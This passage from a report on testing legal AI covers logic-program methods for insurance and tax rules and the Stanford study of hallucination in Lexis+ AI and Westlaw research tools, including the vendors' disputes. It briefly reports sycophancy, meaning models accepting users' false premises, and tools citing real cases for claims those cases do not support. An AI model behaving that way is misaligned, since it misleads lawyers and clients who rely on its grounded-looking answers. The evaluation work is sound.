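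### Cost and auditability

A logic program could be useful even if it were no more accurate than a direct answer from the model. In *Breakthroughs in LLM Reasoning Show a Path Forward for Neuro-symbolic Legal AI*, a CodeX post about the 2024 study, Kant argues that a reasoning model is expensive to run on every claim. If the model writes a program once, the interpreter can use it to decide any number of claims at almost no cost. The interpreter can also show exactly how it reached a decision, which makes the system easier for regulators to check and gives customers reasoning they can contest.

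This kind of audit is limited because a deduction can be valid even when the rule behind it misstates the contract. The program will then make the same mistake for every customer in the same position. All five of o1's programs for advanced reproductive technology scored exactly 0.95, so each was consistently wrong about something. Someone still has to check for such errors, though they are easier to find and fix than intermittent ones. The 2025 study discusses auditability but doesn't measure it.

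*Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (Sójka and Kowalczyk, 2026) reports a test by Delos AI, a company that sells such a system. An LLM first translated four commercial contracts into graphs of rules. For each new event, a small model then picked the relevant rules and a program applied them. The system got 99.5% of 400 events right, against 82.8% for GPT-5.2 reading the full contract each time, and used about a tenth of the tokens. On the one health plan, the scores were 100% and 91%. Most of the overall difference came from a transport contract with many branches, where GPT-5.2 scored 46%. Delos built the test from scenarios in its live traffic on these same contracts, so the results are weak evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar one.

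Logic programs help less when the hard part is making a judgment. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write the rules while four other models extracted the facts of each case. Three of the four scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on airline baggage fees, compared with at most 0.38 when the models worked from the written policy. Logic programs brought no systematic gain on workplace conduct, where the question is whether behavior counts as unsafe. The punch in the face is a similar problem, because deduction is easy once someone has decided whether the injury was accidental. All four models scored exactly 0.31 on income tax. They used the same rules, so the most likely explanation is that the rules were faulty.

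### Later tests on tax law

Two other groups have compared direct answers with logic programs on SARA, the tax test set from which OpenAI's GPT-4 demonstration took its facts. SARA contains nine edited sections of the federal tax code and hand-written Prolog versions of the rules and cases. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026; first posted in 2025) used SARA's 100 questions about how much tax someone owes. The table shows how many each model answered correctly to the nearest dollar.

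| Model | Direct calculation | Model writes rules and facts | Model writes facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 56 | 75 | 81 |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 53 | 86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 | 39 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 | 38 | 40 |

In the last column, the models had the hand-written rules and five similar cases with their translations. Only o3 improved when it had to write everything itself. GPT-5 got fewer answers right that way, but its wrong answers also fell from 24 to 13, because a program that failed to run counted as a refusal to answer.

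A refusal costs a taxpayer less than a badly wrong return, and Jurayj and colleagues estimated the cost of both. They counted overpaid tax in full, charged a 20% penalty on large underpayments, and set the cost of a refusal at $270, the average cost of filing a return. GPT-5 cost $299 per return when it calculated the tax directly, which is worse than refusing every case. The cost fell to $123 when it wrote the whole program and to $16 when it had the hand-written rules. A few large errors can dominate these averages, and the margin of error on the $299 is almost as large as the figure itself.

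Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues tested newer models in *Reasoners or Translators?* (May 2026), using the hand-written rules throughout. The models had to translate only the facts of each case, the step the CodeX researchers had done for them in the guided test.

| Model | Tax owed, direct | Tax owed, Prolog | Yes or no, direct | Yes or no, Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 82% | 83% | 82% |
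| GPT-5.1 | 82% | 83% | 94% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 88% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 88% | 95% | 87% |

Prolog helped every model calculate the tax owed, though it added only about one point for GPT-5.1. On the yes-or-no questions, every model did better by answering directly. Insurance claims also tend to end in a yes or no, so a logic program may not be more accurate for them.

However, contamination may have inflated the direct scores. Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested whether models could pick out SARA's original wording from paraphrases, and estimated contamination at 90% or more for Gemini 3 Pro and about 25% for GPT-4o. When they changed the numbers in both the rules and the cases, GPT-5's direct score on yes-or-no questions that require a calculation fell from 98% to 73%, while its Prolog score stayed at 95%. Memorized answers could explain the drop, but so could harder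 questions, since the false statements in the new set were only 1% to 5% away from the correct tax. O4-mini's Prolog score on tax owed also fell, from 85% to 69%, when only the rules changed, even though it had the same cases to translate.

CodeX lists two projects that continue this line of research. Stanford Law School's *Compound AI*, led by Paul Welter, studies how to combine logic programs with machine learning for legal reasoning. CodeX's *System 2 Legal Reasoning*, named after the psychological term for slow, deliberate thought, aims to have LLMs convert whole bodies of law into logic programs. Its leader, Marzieh Nabi, co-authored both insurance studies. Non-residential fellows lead both projects, and the project descriptions give aims but no test results. In September 2026, CodeX's insurance page still listed the post about the 2024 study among its recent posts.

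## CodeX and the testing of commercial legal AI tools

The studies described so far tested models and programs that the researchers had set up themselves. Legal publishers also sell finished research tools to lawyers. The best-known Stanford test of those tools is *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which covered products from LexisNexis and from Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw. The work came from Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) and Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), according to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), and one of the six authors was at Yale. It is not a CodeX study, and Stanford University (2026) lists RegLab and CodeX as separate groups.

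CodeX is connected to the study mainly through Casetext, which CodeX fellow Pablo Arredondo co-founded and whose staff helped run the bar exam study. The claims that Magesh and colleagues set out to check include Casetext's marketing promise that CoCounsel "does not make up facts" because it answered from reliable sources or not at all. Thomson Reuters bought Casetext for $650 million and told Artificial Lawyer (*Thomson Reuters*, 2024) that the Westlaw tool in the study "leverages innovations in Casetext." The study did not test CoCounsel itself.

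### The questions and the grading

The researchers wrote or collected 202 queries. They preregistered the list on March 22, 2024, before running it, so they could not pick questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong.

| Type of query | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | The four factors that decide fair use in copyright |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Whether private parties in the Eighth Circuit can sue under part of the Voting Rights Act |
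| False premise | 22 | A request for a case that makes it theft to absorb sunlight meant for solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | The year of a decision |

The researchers pasted each query into Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI. All three use retrieval-augmented generation, but Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides written by Thomson Reuters lawyers. GPT-4 answered the same queries with no documents to search. The researchers instructed it to cite cases and not to hedge unless necessary, which probably made it answer some questions it would otherwise have declined.

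The researchers graded answers for correctness and groundedness. An answer was correct if it was relevant and contained no false statements, even minor ones. It did not have to cover the whole question. A correct answer was also grounded if its main claims cited sources that supported them. For example, an answer saying that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage would count as accurate if it cited *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right, and as incomplete if it cited nothing. It would count as a hallucination if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, because that case does not support the claim.

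Three people graded the answers by hand, and a fourth regraded a random sample of 48 without seeing the first grades. The two sets matched 85.4% of the time. Some matches happen by luck, so the researchers also reported Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The kappa of 0.77 implies that chance alone would have produced about 37% agreement. This kappa is good for legal grading, though the reported rates could still shift by a few points.

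### Accuracy and hallucination rates

The percentages below come from the study's published counts. The last column excludes incomplete answers, so it gives the risk when a tool does answer.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, complete answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
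| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Only Lexis+ AI was clearly more trustworthy than GPT-4 when it gave an answer. Ask Practical Law AI had the same overall hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, 17%, but mostly because it left many questions unanswered.

Westlaw's high hallucination rate is partly due to the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. A single false statement fails an answer, and a longer answer has more chances to include one. A lawyer would still have to find that statement, and a longer answer takes longer to check.

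Searching a legal database helped most with unsettled law. On 19 questions where federal appeals courts disagree, GPT-4 hallucinated 12 times, Westlaw six times and Lexis+ AI three times. On 20 questions about well-established rules, GPT-4 hallucinated once, Westlaw nine times and Lexis+ AI never. Well-known rules appear many times in a general model's training data, so searching for them is less necessary.

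### How a tool with the right library still gets the law wrong

The three RAG products show which documents their search found but not the exact passages the model received, so the researchers could identify likely causes of each error but not prove them.

The tools can fail at the first step, the search, because a source with similar wording is not always the right one, as Nay's tax experiment also showed. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine," which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude," an unrelated term. For a question about whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the real issue was negligence. To search well, the tool would have had to identify that issue first.

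A document on the right subject may also have no authority over the question. It may come from the wrong court, or a later case may have overruled it. Lexis+ AI described a rule on searching cars as good law and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, even though *Lopez* overturned the rule.

The model can misread a document even when it has the right one. Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognized players' rights to their creations in the online game Second Life, but the court was only describing an announcement by the game's owner, the defendant. Ask Practical Law AI presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current and cited three articles, all of which discuss the Supreme Court's overruling of the cases it was based on.

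Finally, the tools can cite a real case for a claim it does not support. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI named and linked to a real case whose opinion was written by another judge. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without giving a citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that Westlaw flags as bad law. If so, readers have no source to check for the claims most likely to be false.

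The next table shows how often each cause contributed to a hallucinated answer. Some answers had several causes. Sycophancy means accepting a user's mistaken premise.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor search | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Sycophancy | 6% | 0% | 3% |

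Westlaw's tool often found useful documents and then misread them, so a stronger model might remove many of its errors. Lexis+ AI had more trouble finding the right authority, so a stronger model would help less there unless the model also improved the search.

### The companies' replies

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. In Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial*, the company's Emily Colbert objected that it had not built Ask Practical Law AI for researching cases and statutes and had designed it to decline such questions. This reasonably explains the tool's many incomplete answers, but not the 34 answers in which it made a false or unsupported claim instead of declining.

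Colbert said that AI-Assisted Research was the right product to test. The researchers had asked for access to it three times, and Thomson Reuters had refused. Colbert says the company offered access in the days before publication, while the researchers say the offer came after the first release. The researchers ran their queries on the product in late May and added the results, which were worse than those for Lexis+ AI.

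Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, responded that the tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests. In a post for Thomson Reuters, Dahn wrote that the tests used hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a senior lawyer settling disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford team had used types of question that customers rarely or never ask, but did not say which. The obvious candidates are questions with false premises and questions of factual recall. Excluding those two groups raises the hallucination rate of Westlaw's tool to 37% (56 of the remaining 150 queries), with 45% of queries answered accurately.

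Some of the remaining 150 may also be unusual, and Magesh and colleagues don't claim that their rates match everyday use. They chose hard questions to test whether RAG had solved hallucination, as the marketing implied. By Thomson Reuters' own figure, about one answer in ten is inaccurate, which supports their conclusion that it had not. A company executive had said in February 2024 that RAG cut hallucinations "to nearly zero," but appeared to mean only invented cases and statutes.

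LexisNexis also disputed the rate. Its chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, said the company's own data suggested a much lower one, according to *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* in Law360, which LexisNexis owns. He also said that users can open the linked citations. Magesh and colleagues reply that a working link proves little, because a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would also have real citations. Within days, LexisNexis (2024) was promoting the study's comparisons of Lexis+ AI with its rival.

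These results are all for products from spring 2024. LexisNexis released a second-generation version soon after the tests, and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4. The rates therefore can't be applied to what either company sells in late 2026, but the ways a search can miss the governing law are still worth checking for.

### CodeX's own work

None of the CodeX projects listed in Stanford Law School's *Projects* tests the accuracy of commercial legal tools. The closest is the Legal AI Maturity Study, which aims to measure how much a group of top law firms use AI and how advanced that use is. It will follow trends across models, agents and legal platforms, and compare firms by size, practice area and type of work. The project's description gives no results. Because the study measures how firms use AI tools, not the quality of their output, a firm could score highly even if its tools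 produced bad research.

Simple adoption figures no longer distinguish large firms from one another. Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) reports that all 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that gave details of their technology said they had used legal AI tools in 2025. A firm counts as a user whether ten of its lawyers use a tool or all of them do. CodeX's study could be useful if it shows which tasks the tools perform.

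In *Sustaining Innovation in Legal AI*, a white paper based on CodeX's experience of building prototypes, Garg and Ma discuss why adoption has been slow. One obstacle is that attorney-client privilege and firms' commercial interests keep legal documents private, so developers struggle to get good training data. Outside testers have the same trouble getting realistic documents.

CodeX is also linked to LegalBench, the collection of legal reasoning tests that includes Nay's bill-matching task. In most of the tasks, the model must give a legal analysis of a supplied text, such as a contract clause or a set of facts. In others, it must state a rule or identify what the Supreme Court decided. A high score is evidence that a model can reason about law it is given, but a research tool also has to find that law. Magesh and colleagues therefore took some LegalBench questions, turned the multiple-choice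 ones into open questions and checked the sources in the answers.

### Newer evidence from other Stanford groups

A study from Stanford Law School's liftlab, which is also separate from CodeX, was much more favorable to AI. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues (2026) asked 16 law professors to write and answer 40 questions that contracts students might ask. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM also answered them, according to ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*. The professors then compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them.

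Across 2,918 comparisons, the AI answers won 75% of the time on average. The professors flagged 3.5% of AI answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers. The models did about as well as the best professor. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* reports that the researchers matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, so the professors were not simply rewarding longer replies.

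This result is consistent with the RegLab results because the task was different. Contracts is a standard law school course, and its main rules are the kind of law that even GPT-4 usually got right without a database. Students' questions also rarely depend on whether a court has recently overruled a case. The study measured which answer professors preferred, and Nyarko cautions that it does not settle how AI tutors should be used to help students learn.

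Professors' judgments are somewhat unreliable. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading written legal answers, cites a test in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. The agreement between one professor's grades and the others' was 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Nyarko and colleagues found that their professors' preferences were consistent, perhaps because choosing the better of two answers is easier than giving a mark. They also propose using an LLM to judge further models. The RegLab team had rejected automatic grading for its test because the grader would need to know whether each cited case was still good law.

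Neel Guha, who took part in the liftlab study, led a 2026 paper on why reliable tests of legal AI are scarce. In "There's No Free Benchmark," Guha and coauthors from RegLab, liftlab and HAI argue that the people who run a test shape its results, because their own incentives and limits affect how they choose the questions, scoring and setup, according to Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026). The dispute over Westlaw fits this argument. Thomson Reuters had its customers' real questions but also had a product to sell. The Stanford team had no such stake, but it had to ask the company for access and guess what lawyers would want to know.

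If funding is ample, Guha and colleagues recommend that a public body run neutral tests, as the US standards agency NIST does for facial recognition. If funding is scarce, they recommend that testers concentrate on areas such as bankruptcy and child custody, where people without lawyers are most likely to rely on ordinary chatbots. Daniel Ho, who directs RegLab and co-wrote both this paper and the 2024 study, points to more than 1,700 legal cases involving hallucinated facts, cases or laws. The count is evidence of real harm, but it doesn't identify which products caused it or measure how often they fail. If CodeX began to test products, its own independence would be open to question, because its corporate affiliates include legal AI companies such as Norm Ai.
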